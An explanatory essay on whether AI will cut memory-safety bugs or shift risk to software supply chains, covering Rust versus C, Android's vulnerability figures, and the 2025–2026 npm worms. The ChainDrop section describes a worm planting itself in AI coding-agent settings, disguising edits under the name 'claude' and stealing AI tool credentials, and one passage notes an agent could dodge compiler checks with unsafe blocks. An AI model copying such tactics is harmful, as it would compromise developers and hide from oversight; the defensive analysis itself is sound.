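# Whether AI will reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities or shift the main security risk to software supply chains

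## Memory errors, dependencies and attack surface

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner never intended, such as hand over private data or run the attacker's code. In operating systems, browsers and other software that has to be fast, the most common serious vulnerabilities have long been memory errors, which are mistakes that the programming languages C and C++ make easy. *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, an article by Bob Lord for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cites figures from both Microsoft and Google that put the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors at around 70%. In 2025 and 2026 a different kind of attack became frequent, in which attackers put malicious code into packages that other people use to build software, and so reach anyone who installs them. AI is relevant to both problems because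 AI systems write code, translate it between languages and search it for flaws, and coding agents (AI systems that write code, run commands and install packages with limited supervision) also choose which packages to install.

### Memory errors

In C, a programmer asks for a block of memory, uses it, and frees it when the program no longer needs it. The programmer is responsible for staying inside the block and for not using it after freeing it. A C compiler will accept the fragment below, perhaps with a warning, although it contains two errors.

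```c
int *scores = malloc(3 * sizeof(int));  /* ask for room for three numbers */
scores[0] = 70; scores[1] = 85; scores[2] = 90;

int a = scores[i];   /* i comes from outside the program */
free(scores);        /* give the memory back */
int b = scores[0];   /* read it again anyway */
```

The line that sets `a` works as long as `i` is 0, 1 or 2. If someone supplies 99, the program tries to read the hundredth number in a block that holds three. C treats this out-of-bounds access as "undefined behaviour", which means the language standard doesn't specify what happens next. The program may crash, or it may continue with whatever is stored at that address, which could be part of somebody's password. Writing past the end of the block is called a buffer overflow, and it can overwrite neighbouring data.

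The last line is a use-after-free. By the time it runs, the system may have given the same memory to another part of the program, so the old pointer (the stored address) may now point to that part's data. MITRE's *CWE-416*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists the possible consequences: a crash, a data leak, corruption of valid data and, if the reused block holds function addresses, execution of an attacker's code. In one of MITRE's examples, the program frees a block when an error occurs, and a logging routine later uses the same block. Each piece of code looks reasonable by itself, and in a large program the two can be thousands of lines apart.

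A memory-safety vulnerability, or memory error, is therefore a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not.

### Memory-safe languages and unsafe code

Here are the same steps in Rust, a language that aims at the speed of C.

```rust
let scores = vec![70, 85, 90];
let a = scores[i];    // stops the program if i is 3 or more
drop(scores);         // give the memory back
let b = scores[0];    // the compiler rejects this line
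```

Rust catches the out-of-bounds read at run time. It compares `i` with the length of the list, and if `i` is too large, the program panics, which means it prints an error, cleans up and quits, as The Rust Book describes in *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!*. An attacker who controls `i` can still crash the program, which is a nuisance if the program is a server, but can't read memory outside the list.

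Rust's compiler rejects the use-after-free before the program can run. Under the rules in The Rust Book's *What Is Ownership?*, every block of this kind has exactly one owner, and `drop` takes ownership away from `scores`, so the compiler refuses any later use of that name. The Rust Book's *References and Borrowing* covers a subtler case. Suppose a program keeps a pointer to the third number in a full list and then adds a fourth. To make room, the program copies the list into a larger block and frees the old one, leaving the pointer aimed at freed memory. The compiler rejects this as well, because it does not allow code to change data while another part of the program still holds a pointer to it.

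Rust, Java, Python and Go are among the memory-safe languages, whose compiler or runtime rules out memory errors in ordinary code. Java, Python and Go mostly rely on a garbage collector, a component that runs alongside the program and frees memory once nothing refers to it. Garbage collection slows programs somewhat, which is a large part of why C and C++ survived in browsers and operating systems. According to README's *Memory safety is the first step, not the last, towards secure software*, Google credits its move to Rust, Java and Kotlin with a fall in Android's memory-safety flaws.

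The definition specifies "ordinary code" because nearly every memory-safe language has some way around its own checks. In *Defining the memory safe problem*, the engineer Alex Gaynor therefore judges a language by what it allows by default. Rust passes this test because programmers have to ask for the dangerous operations explicitly. Gaynor also requires evidence that a language leads to more vulnerabilities in practice before calling it memory-unsafe. Go can in principle produce memory errors, but they turn up too rarely for it to count as memory-unsafe.

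Rust programmers can bypass some of the compiler's checks by marking code as `unsafe`, but they must then guarantee that code's memory safety themselves. The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust* explains that the language allows this because the compiler rejects some valid programs it cannot verify, and because low-level work, such as interacting directly with hardware, needs operations that no compiler can check. The `unsafe` marker permits five extra operations, including accessing memory through a raw pointer and calling functions marked `unsafe`. Functions written in C are usually treated as unsafe too. The compiler's other checks still apply.

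The same chapter gives the example of a standard-library function that splits a list into two parts that the program can change separately. The parts do not overlap, but the compiler rejects the split in safe code because it treats them as two claims on the same list. The library's programmers therefore wrote the split in unsafe code, preceded by a check that the dividing point is not beyond the end of the list. Without that check, safe code could corrupt memory by calling the function. The Rust Reference's *Behavior considered undefined* calls such a function "unsound" and makes whoever writes unsafe code responsible for preventing this. A reviewer looking for memory errors in a Rust program can therefore begin with the blocks marked unsafe.

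Memory safety does not prevent logic errors. A web service that lets anyone delete its database without logging in is just as vulnerable in Rust as in C. Gaynor notes that some people expect safe languages to reduce logic flaws too, but that this claim lacks empirical support.

### Dependencies

Most programs consist mainly of dependencies, which are code that the programs' own developers didn't write. Developers download most dependencies from public package registries such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and crates.io for Rust. Installing a package also installs the packages it needs, the packages those need, and so on. These additional packages are called transitive dependencies.

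The lower layers are much the larger part. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) looked at packages that have any dependencies at all. The median such package on npm named two directly, but half of them pulled in at least 21 more indirectly, and for Rust packages the figure was 41. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) followed npm over time. Between 2011 and 2018 the average package went from 1.3 direct dependencies to 2.8, while its transitive ones grew to about 80. (That is an average, which a few very large trees pull up, where the 2017 figures are medians.)

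Complete applications contain far more. The security company Black Duck audits its customers' code every year, and its 2026 report covers 947 codebases. The average application had 1,180 open-source components, up from 911, according to Positive Technologies' *Toxic Dependencies* (2026). Companies that pay for an audit are not a random sample, but there is no obvious reason they would use ten times as many packages as everyone else. Synopsys reports that 64% of the components in the previous year's edition were transitive.

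Developers often don't know which packages their software indirectly depends on. When the developer of left-pad, a tiny npm package, withdrew it in 2016, more than 5,000 other packages broke, over 2% of the registry at the time. Some of their maintainers had not known they depended on it.

Most open source projects have a single maintainer. Josh Bressers, writing for Open Source Security (2025), counted about 7 million such projects among the 11.8 million that the index ecosyste.ms tracks. The index has no maintainer count for another 4 million, so the share is roughly nine in ten where the number is known. Many single-maintainer projects are surely abandoned or trivial, but Bressers also found that about half of the 13,000 most downloaded npm packages have one maintainer, a figure that BMann Consulting's *Open Source is one person* quotes. Stealing one person's password can therefore be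 enough to change code that many companies run.

Installing a package can also run code, because a package may carry install scripts, which are commands that do setup such as compiling a component for the user's machine. Until mid-2026 npm ran these scripts automatically for every package in the dependency tree, including ones several layers down. Such a script has the same rights as the developer who typed the command, as the engineer Stéphane Robert points out, or as the automated build server if the command ran there. On a developer's computer, it can read any file the developer can, and those files tend to include the passwords and keys for publishing other software.

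GitHub, which owns npm, changed the default in version 12 so that dependencies' scripts run only if the project has explicitly approved them (*Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). This closes one route of attack but does not restrict the package's main code, which runs with the program's permissions as soon as the finished program uses it.

### Vulnerable dependencies and compromised ones

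Two different things can be wrong with a dependency, and a good deal of writing on the subject runs them together.

A vulnerable dependency contains an accidental flaw. To exploit it, an attacker must find a way to reach the flaw in a particular program, and many programs never call the faulty function. In a dependency compromise, an attacker deliberately puts malicious code into a dependency, for instance by stealing a maintainer's credentials and releasing a new version under the trusted name. The malicious code does its damage when it runs, without the attacker having to find a flaw, and a package worm also uses stolen credentials to infect further packages. Dependency compromise is the most common form of supply-chain attack, an attack that reaches its victim through software or a build step that the victim trusts.

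The best defence against an accidental flaw is to install the corrected version at once, but the best defence against a malicious release is to wait, because other people may spot the problem first. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now holds back routine new versions until they are at least three days old but sends out security fixes immediately.

Researchers tend to treat vulnerable dependencies separately from malicious code. *PyPitfall* (2025), a study of Python packages, covers known vulnerabilities that legitimate packages pull in unintentionally and excludes malicious packages. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), the record of a meeting of industry practitioners, gives vulnerable dependencies and malicious commits a chapter each. Industry reports are less careful about the distinction. On the page presenting its 2026 audit, Black Duck (2026) writes that the mean number of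 open-source vulnerabilities per codebase has more than doubled, and argues that this is urgent by citing a survey in which 65% of organisations reported a software supply-chain attack in the past year. The first figure counts accidental flaws that a scanner matched against a list, while the second comes from survey answers about attacks, so either could rise while the other fell.

### A memory error inside a dependency: WebP

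Memory errors and dependency risk are separate ideas, but a single incident can involve both. The best-known example, from September 2023, involved libwebp, an open-source C library used by most software that displays WebP images. The library allocated a block of memory whose size came from a table of precomputed values. For certain malformed images, the table's value was too small, and the library wrote past the end of the block. An image sent to a victim could therefore corrupt memory in the program that opened it.

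Apple's security team reported the flaw to Google, which shipped a fix for Chrome five days later and warned that an exploit was already in use. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, a technical account from that month, argues that it was probably the same flaw that Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, had just found being exploited on the iPhone of someone at a Washington civil society organisation. That attack installed Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, without the owner touching anything.

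Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing libwebp for years, feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it broke, and the faulty part was well covered. But an image had to meet a long series of exact conditions to trigger the overflow, and failing any one of them only produced an error. After the fix, Google released a new fuzzer aimed at this routine. Isosceles ran it for a while on the old version of libwebp, and it still missed the bug. Isosceles guesses that the attackers found the bug by reading the code.

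Fixing libwebp was only the first step, because the many programs that contain it also had to be updated. Chrome and Apple's systems had updates within days, while Android had yet to publish a fix when Isosceles wrote about the flaw. Programs in memory-safe languages were affected too. GitLab's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) lists the flaw under a Rust package named webp, and OSV's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023), a record in a public vulnerability database, links it to two Rust advisories and several Python ones. The developers of the affected packages may have made no memory errors themselves. Rust and Python packages often wrap an existing C library because rewriting it is a lot of work, and the wrapper inherits the library's flaws. Some copies of a library are also hard to find. Black Duck's auditors found about 16% of open-source dependencies only by searching for copied or embedded code, which standard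 scanners miss.

In the terms above, libwebp was a vulnerable dependency and its flaw was a memory-safety vulnerability. It was not a dependency compromise, because nobody had planted the flaw. The flaw is also hard to count, because it received more than one CVE number, the identifier used in the public list of known vulnerabilities. It was listed as CVE-2023-4863, a Chrome bug, and then as CVE-2023-5129, a libwebp bug. NVD's *CVE-2023-5129* now marks the second number as a rejected duplicate. If Isosceles is right about the iPhone attack, Apple's entry for its own image software is a third number for the same mistake.

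### Attack surface and the question

The WebP flaw was so valuable to attackers because browsers and phones constantly open images from strangers. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can supply input to it or run code in it, and libwebp was part of a very large one. A program that uses the same library only to resize its owner's photographs has the same bug but much less exposure.

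Gaynor gives the extreme example of a physics simulation that works only on data its users trust. It could be full of memory errors and no attacker would have a way to use them, although Gaynor adds that the errors start to matter if a research prototype turns into a product. The example leaves out dependencies. If the simulation's developers build it from eighty packages by people they have never met, any of those people, or anyone who steals their credentials, can run code on the developers' machines. The simulation therefore has an attack surface even though it receives no hostile input.

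Some expect AI to make memory errors rare by writing new code in memory-safe languages, translating old C and C++ into them, and finding the errors that remain. Others expect the main security risk to move to the software supply chain, because AI increases the amount of outside code that people and coding agents install, and because a malicious package can do harm whatever language it is written in. A third view is that risk depends more on attack surface, meaning what an attacker can reach and with what permissions, than on programming language.

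## The view that AI will make memory errors rare

This view involves three steps: using safe languages for new code, translating old code, and repairing what remains. The last two have only recently begun. Early examples of translation are the rewrites of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and giflib, an image library. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aims to automate the translation of C into safe Rust. AI systems have also begun to search Firefox for errors.

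Most of the evidence so far concerns new code, because Google has been shifting Android's new code to memory-safe languages since about 2019. There is also a mathematical argument that this change alone would achieve most of the reduction in memory errors, even if nobody ever translates the old code.

### Android since 2019

Google's Android team steered new development towards Rust, Java and Kotlin and left most of the existing C and C++ in place. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019. The security firm ThreatDown reports 85 for 2022. In September 2024, Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* counted 27 for the year so far and projected 36. The news site The Hacker News later put the 2024 total at under 50. According to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025), memory errors fell from 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and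 below 20% in 2025.

A share can also fall because other kinds of flaw multiply, and that happened to some extent in Android. If Google's counts and percentages cover the same flaws, Android had about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. If that number had stayed at 70, memory errors would still have made up about a third of the 2024 total. The number of memory errors is a better measure than their share, and it fell by roughly 84% in five years.

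Google does not appear to have published a memory-safety share for 2026. Its monthly security bulletins are a poor substitute because they combine all kinds of flaws and their totals vary widely. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports more than 200 fixes for November, while The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026) gives 85 for December. November's total alone exceeds the roughly 150 vulnerabilities of all kinds that Google's percentages imply for all of 2024. Either people are now finding far more flaws or the two totals were counted differently. If many of the extra flaws turned out to be memory errors in old C and C++ code, the claim that such errors are steadily declining would need revising.

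Google also reports that the safer code took less work, which matters because teams might otherwise abandon the switch. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, developers rolled back (withdrew after merging) Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. The comparison controls fairly well for differences between programmers but less well for differences between tasks. A Rust change is probably more likely to belong to a new component, while a C++ change often touches old code that many other parts depend on, which may explain some of the gap in rollbacks.

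### Why old code gets safer

It seems odd that memory errors could fall so far while most of Android was still in C and C++. Google's explanation is that memory errors sit mostly in new code. Developers and outside researchers keep finding errors and fixing them, so a given piece of code contains fewer as it ages. Google models this in the way physicists model radioactive decay:

$$D(t) = D_0\,e^{-t/\lambda}$$

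Here $D_0$ is the vulnerability density of new code, $D(t)$ is the density $t$ years later, and $\lambda$ is the average time a vulnerability survives. Half of the original vulnerabilities are gone after $\lambda \ln 2$ years.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), which Google cites, estimates when more than 5,000 vulnerabilities entered the code of 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL, and when developers removed them. The lifetimes fit an exponential curve well, with an average of about 1,500 days, or 4.1 years, and a half-life of 1,041 days. For Android and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, Google uses an average of 2.5 years. Five-year-old code has $e^{5/4.1} \approx 3.4$ times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code if the average is 4.1 years, and $e^{5/2.5} \approx 7.4$ times fewer if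 it is 2.5 years.

Suppose a team has for decades added the same amount of C++ every year, and each year's code brings in 100 memory errors. People then also find about 100 a year, since otherwise the stock would keep growing. One day the team starts writing all new code in Rust and leaves the old code alone except for fixes. Ignoring the few errors that Rust would add, the number found per year falls like this:

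| Years after the switch | Found per year if errors last 2.5 years on average | Found per year if errors last 4.1 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 67 | 78 |
| 3 | 30 | 48 |
| 5 | 14 | 30 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |

Now suppose the team instead keeps writing new C++ but rewrites in Rust every line more than five years old. With a 2.5-year average lifetime, only $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the remaining errors are in code that old, so people would still find 86 errors a year. The rewrite, a huge project, removes 14% of the errors, while writing new code in Rust removes 86% within five years. (With a 4.1-year lifetime, the figures are 30% and 70%.) This is why Google advises making it easy for Rust to work alongside old C++ rather than replacing the C++ wholesale.

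Because a real team can't switch overnight, Google simulated a slower change in which the codebase doubles every six years and new code moves to memory-safe languages over ten years. The number of memory errors drops sharply by the end, even though the amount of memory-unsafe code has grown.

Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell faster than the formula can easily explain. If Google had stopped adding C and C++ in 2019, a 2.5-year lifetime would have cut the count from 223 to about 30 by 2024. The projection for 2024 was 36, nearly as low, even though Google kept adding C++ throughout those years, and added more C++ than Rust until about 2024. Something else must have helped, unless Android's errors are found much faster than the model assumes. Google suggests that its parallel work on hardening the old C and C++ may have contributed.

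Old code may also be less safe than the formula makes it look, because the lifetimes come only from vulnerabilities that somebody found. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that where discoveries do tail off, the cause may be that people are looking less hard. Among the vulnerabilities whose origin they could trace exactly, four of the five longest-lived were memory errors in Linux that had survived for around 5,000 days, more than 13 years. A fuzzer found two of them in USB drivers. Across the whole sample, average lifetimes rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that developers were adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them.

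Shi, Zou and colleagues found more reassuring evidence for decay in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They followed the operating system OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and both became less vulnerable with time. They also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. If that holds elsewhere, waiting for C and C++ programmers to get better won't achieve much, which strengthens the case for changing the language. I expect decay to be slower in neglected code, and cheap AI bug-finding could expose many old errors at once.

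### One near-miss in five million lines

Vander Stoep of Google estimates from historical data that Android's C and C++ code has close to 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. The figure for Android's Rust code is 0.2 per million lines, based on a single bug.

CrabbyAVIF is a Rust library that decodes AVIF images, a job much like libwebp's. In 2025 Google found a similar error, a buffer overflow, in CrabbyAVIF's unsafe code. Google fixed the bug before any public release and gave it a CVE number, CVE-2025-48530, to prioritize the fix. The Hacker News lists its severity as 8.1 out of 10. Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the bug. Scudo surrounds large blocks with guard pages, which are stretches of memory the program can't access, so an overflow crashes the program instead of silently corrupting data. The crash also helped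 Google identify the bug, although Android's crash reports didn't make the cause clear, which slowed the response.

Android contained roughly 5 million lines of Rust at the time, so one potential vulnerability works out to 0.2 per million lines. Dividing 1,000 by 0.2 gives 5,000, which Vander Stoep rounds down to "more than 1000x".

A rate based on one bug is very uncertain. The usual statistical method for rare events gives a plausible range of about 0.005 to 1.1 bugs per million lines. Even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than 1,000, so chance can't explain the gap.

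A more serious objection is that the comparison sets old C and C++ against new Rust. People have had many years to find the errors in the old code, but Google added little Rust before 2023. The decay formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If Android's Rust is 18 months old on average and its errors last 4.1 years, people should have found about 30% of them by now. The true density would then be about three times the measured figure, at 0.6 or 0.7.

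The figure of 1,000 memory errors per million lines is also suspicious. Until about 2024 Google was adding C++ to Android faster than Rust, and Rust reached 5 million lines within a few years. At that error rate, the new C++ would have added well over 1,000 memory errors a year, yet the highest yearly count in Google's series is 223. Perhaps the 1,000 describes the components that attackers and researchers examine most closely. Vander Stoep doesn't explain how Google calculated it and gives no separate figure for C++ from the same years as the Rust.

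Even if the real average for C and C++ is only 100, and the real figure for Rust is triple the top of its statistical range of 1.1 to allow for undiscovered errors, Rust is still about 30 times better. The evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "a thousand times safer", but no reasonable correction makes the advantage small.

Unsafe code is where Rust could most obviously lose its advantage over C and C++. About 4% of Android's Rust, or around 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the C and C++ rate of 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, those blocks would contain about 200, and at 100 per million they would contain about 20. Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests that this is because unsafe blocks keep most of Rust's checks, programmers confine the risky operations to small areas they can reason about separately, and reviewers examine those areas more closely.

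A month after his post, Linux developers announced the first CVE in the kernel's Rust code, together with more than 150 flaws in C code. The Rust flaw was in a new version of Binder, the driver through which parts of Android communicate. Two parts of the code could change the same list at the same time, and OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) traces the problem to an unsafe operation. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* reports that the flaw causes only crashes, although OSV's severity score of 7.8 is based on an attacker also being able to read and alter data. Counting the flaw alongside CrabbyAVIF would double the Rust density to 0.4, which changes little.

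### How AI might speed up the change

Google's figures don't show an effect of AI. Android's count of memory-safety vulnerabilities had already dropped from 223 to 85 by 2022, before coding agents were in use, and Google doesn't credit AI for the decline in either of its posts. The Android figures are evidence of what happens when developers write new code in memory-safe languages. There is much less evidence on whether AI will cause other organisations to do the same.

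The best argument that AI will make memory errors rare is that coding agents can use compiler feedback to correct them. If an agent writes a use-after-free in C, the program may well pass its tests, because the freed block often still holds the old data, and the agent moves on. In Rust, the compiler's error message identifies the faulty line and shows where the program gave up ownership of the memory. The agent can correct the line and try again within seconds, without waiting for a person to notice the error.

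Niko Matsakis, who co-leads Rust's language design team, makes a broader version of this argument. In his experience, agents often produce work that passes the first few tests and then fails in some bizarre way, so tests alone can't keep them on track (Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*). A strict type system, the rules a compiler uses to decide which programs to accept, catches some of these failures early. He quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who called Rust perfect for agents because code that compiles is roughly correct. Matsakis sees some truth in this but warns that a type system can't establish that a program does what its user wanted. The compiler gives a much stronger guarantee against memory errors, at least outside unsafe code. An agent could still get around the compiler's checks by putting the offending lines in an unsafe block, but a project can have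 the compiler reject such blocks.

Matsakis also expects agents to remove the main obstacle to using Rust, which is that it is hard to learn (summary of his talk *RIIIR*, 2026). In the Rust project's interviews, several experienced programmers agreed, and the founder of a consulting company described hiring 20 to 25 school leavers and training them as Rust programmers with AI filling the gaps (LeVasseur, *The many journeys of learning Rust*, 2026). LeVasseur points out that this is one company's account, and that the interviews mostly missed people who had tried Rust and given up.

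There are signs that a lot of new code is being written in Rust. Matsakis quotes the Rust developer David Tolnay as saying that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust in 2026 so far as in the previous nine years combined. Amazon's new aws-emulator lets developers test against a local copy of its cloud services. A large group of AI agents wrote it in Rust, making 29,684 commits (recorded changes) in its first three weeks (Willison, 2026).

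But agents make other difficult languages easier too. Ronacher (2026), in *Fast and Hard Code*, argues that a programmer's familiarity with a language no longer matters much, and that people now choose languages more on their marketing. This helps Rust, but it also helps Zig, a newer language that is not memory-safe. Ronacher's examples include a Zig component in a Cloudflare service. Rails at Scale's *AI Coding Agents Are Removing Programming Language Barriers* (2025) describes a Shopify engineer who used AI to get into compiler work that requires C as well as Rust. A university professor told the Rust project that in an embedded-programming course, the C students could get their project from a language model, while the Rust students had to build theirs themselves. Models have improved since many of these experiences, but there is no particular reason for the improvement to favour Rust.

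This matters because the decay argument depends on the amount of new unsafe-language code, which may not fall even if Rust's share rises. In the example above, the team's new C++ introduced 100 memory errors a year. If agents tripled the team's C++ output at the same quality, people would eventually find 300 a year, even if the agents also wrote twenty times as much Rust. Tolnay's figure for Meta would be much more informative alongside the corresponding figure for C++.

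The last difficulty is that Google is not a typical software company. It has its own Rust training course, a hardened allocator that made its one near-miss harmless, and engineers who review each other's unsafe code carefully. A small firm whose agents write Rust that nobody reads closely might well have more unsafe code and more errors in it. But good engineers don't seem to be enough. Google also develops Chromium, which in 2024 was only starting to move to memory-safe languages, and ThreatDown reports that about 70% of Chromium's serious security bugs were still memory errors. The compiler also checks ordinary Rust code the same way for everyone. Other organisations should therefore see a large part of Android's improvement if they stop writing new C and C++, but probably a smaller one than Google's wherever they rely on unsafe code.

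## The view that the main risk is moving to the supply chain

If memory errors become rare, attackers will need another way into computers, and many may choose to steal the credentials that developers use to publish packages. Exploiting a memory error is hard because an attacker has to find an unfixed flaw, use it to take control of the program, and get past defences such as the guard pages that made CrabbyAVIF's overflow harmless. That work is wasted once the developers fix the flaw. An attacker with a maintainer's credentials needs no flaw in the victims' code, because the victims download and run the malicious version of the package themselves.

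One theft can also reach many victims. AWS argues in *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (July 2026, updated in August) that, for attackers who want money, compromising a few very popular packages is far more efficient than attacking organisations one at a time.

Memory-safe languages don't prevent supply-chain attacks. Most npm and PyPI packages are written in JavaScript and Python, which are memory-safe, yet the worst package attacks of 2025 and 2026 happened on those two registries. These attacks may show what software security will look like when ordinary code has few memory errors. Rust projects are in principle exposed to the same risk, since they also rely heavily on outside packages. A team that replaces a self-contained C library with a Rust version could remove its memory errors but have to trust dozens more outside developers.

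### How a package worm spreads

A package worm is malicious code that publishes itself. Microsoft describes the cycle in its analysis of ChainDrop, the worm that hit npm in August 2026. Someone installs a poisoned version of a package on their own computer or on a build server. The malicious code runs, usually through an install script, and searches the machine for passwords, keys and tokens (strings that programs use in place of a password). If one of these lets its owner publish packages, the worm finds out which packages the owner controls, adds a copy of itself to each, and publishes them as routine updates. When other people install the updates, the same thing happens on their machines.

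The infected packages still work because the worm doesn't change their original code. Most people who install one don't publish packages, so the worm can steal from them but can't spread to new packages through them. But some publishers control many packages, and ChainDrop infected 141 belonging to one company, ServiceTitan. Trent (2026) points out in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that the attackers have nothing left to do after the first infection.

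### From Shai-Hulud to the TeamPCP campaigns

Attackers were stealing maintainers' access before worms automated the spread of malicious code. On 8 September 2025, they tricked the maintainer of debug and chalk, two small npm packages that a huge number of JavaScript programs use, and released versions designed to steal cryptocurrency. Unlike those versions, the Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared later that month, spread by itself. A second version of the worm followed in November. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers Shai-Hulud the turning point after which attacks on npm became more frequent and more sophisticated.

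In March 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP showed that attackers could also use security tools to break into other software. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* traces how the group used a hijacked account on 19 March to release a poisoned version of Trivy, a scanner that companies run to find flaws in their software. The affected build systems included that of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that programs use to send requests to many AI models. On 24 March TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

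In late April the group turned to npm with a family of worms that researchers call Mini Shai-Hulud. The table lists the main npm compromises from then until August. Most of the counts come from Unit 42. The Mastra count comes from Makari's *Over 140 popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack*, and the keyv count comes from Likhith's *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026), an analysis by the security company StepSecurity.

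| Date in 2026 | Where it began | How the attackers got in | npm packages affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | SAP developer tools | Badly configured release process | 4 |
| 11 May | TanStack web libraries | Weaknesses in the automated build | 169 |
| 19 May | AntV charting libraries | A maintainer's account | 323 |
| 1 June | Red Hat cloud packages | An employee's GitHub account | At least 32 |
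| 17 June | Mastra, a framework for AI agents | Takeover of Mastra's section of npm | 141 |
| 4 August | keyv (ChainDrop) | A maintainer's GitHub account | 444 |

The TanStack attack was unusual because it began without stolen credentials. An outsider proposed a change to the project, and weaknesses in the build system let that change interfere with a later official release. Unit 42 counted 84 malicious releases in six minutes. The worm then spread to other organisations' packages, including the official JavaScript client of the AI company Mistral.

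The next evening somebody published the worm's full source code. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that people claiming to belong to TeamPCP invited others to adapt the code. The copies on GitHub soon disappeared, but the code was already circulating. Unit 42 warns that investigators can no longer attribute an attack to TeamPCP just because the code resembles the group's work. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) concludes that ChainDrop was heavily based on this public version.

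### ChainDrop

keyv is a JavaScript library for storing data, and it gets about 154 million downloads a week, largely because other packages depend on it. According to Likhith, attackers took control of the GitHub account of its maintainer, Jared Wray. Shortly after 09:00 UTC on 4 August 2026 they added malicious code to keyv's source, in a change that looked like preparation for a normal release. At 09:35 the project's own release system published the result as keyv 6.0.0. The release had valid provenance, the signed record of where and how a package was built, because the record was accurate: the project's system really had built it from the project's source.

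Within an hour the attackers had done the same to ten more of Wray's packages, including two that ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript, depends on. The worm was already spreading without the attackers' help, and had first appeared in someone else's package at 09:38, three minutes after the release of keyv 6.0.0. By 13:20 it had reached 433 packages outside Wray's projects, from at least a dozen unrelated organisations such as the delivery company Deliveroo and the photo-editing company Picsart.

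The first public warning came at 10:17, and npm began removing malicious versions at 10:39. keyv was back to a safe version by about 11:15, roughly 100 minutes after the malicious release. Some other packages took much longer, and npm was still offering two malicious versions by default when Likhith last updated the analysis at 18:10.

ChainDrop relied on install scripts, which npm 12 no longer runs without approval. But users get that protection only if they upgrade, which Microsoft advised them to do after the attack.

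The worm could also start without anyone installing a package. It used stolen GitHub credentials to add itself to projects' settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Opening an affected project could then run the worm. It recorded these changes under the name "claude" so that they looked like an AI assistant's routine edits. It also collected login details for various AI coding tools.

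The worm's changes to Claude Code's settings got a lot of attention, but they may not have worked. In the copy Unit 42 analyzed, only the VS Code settings led to the malicious program. The Claude Code settings started a loader that looked for a file in the wrong folder. Other copies may have differed, and the mistake would be easy to fix in a later worm.

Reports of ChainDrop's size vary widely. Likhith counted 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions, while TechRadar wrote of more than 1,300 infected packages. Most of the difference arises because TechRadar counted versions as packages. Its own article quotes the security company Aikido as finding 868 packages "across 1381 versions". Versions far outnumbered packages because the worm often republished many old versions of the same package. *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026),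 from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA Singapore), uses the right unit, giving "over 1,300 package versions".

The 868 looks wrong too. HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* gives 434 packages for the same 1,381 versions, and 868 is exactly twice 434, so somebody probably counted every package twice. The corrected count is close to 444 and to the 452 given by the security company Integrity360. The version counts still disagree. Integrity360's 2,251 is close to Likhith's total but far above 1,381, which may be an earlier tally or may leave out some of the republished old versions. Trent was still reporting 1,300 packages in October.

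### The autumn of 2026

Attacks continued after ChainDrop, though none of the cases below had a comparable known reach. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reports that in late August attackers released ten malicious versions of a tool that generates code for web applications, all with valid provenance. In early September Aikido found a Shai-Hulud worm in four npm releases after 111 days without a sighting. Researchers had already documented this version, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026), so recognising known malicious code was evidently not enough to keep it off npm.

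Later that month attackers compromised MemOS, which gives AI agents a long-term memory, on both npm and PyPI. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes the theft of developers' secrets. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on a worm that struck both registries, adds that the malicious code ran when somebody used the package normally, not during installation. npm 12's restriction on install scripts does not stop code that runs this way.

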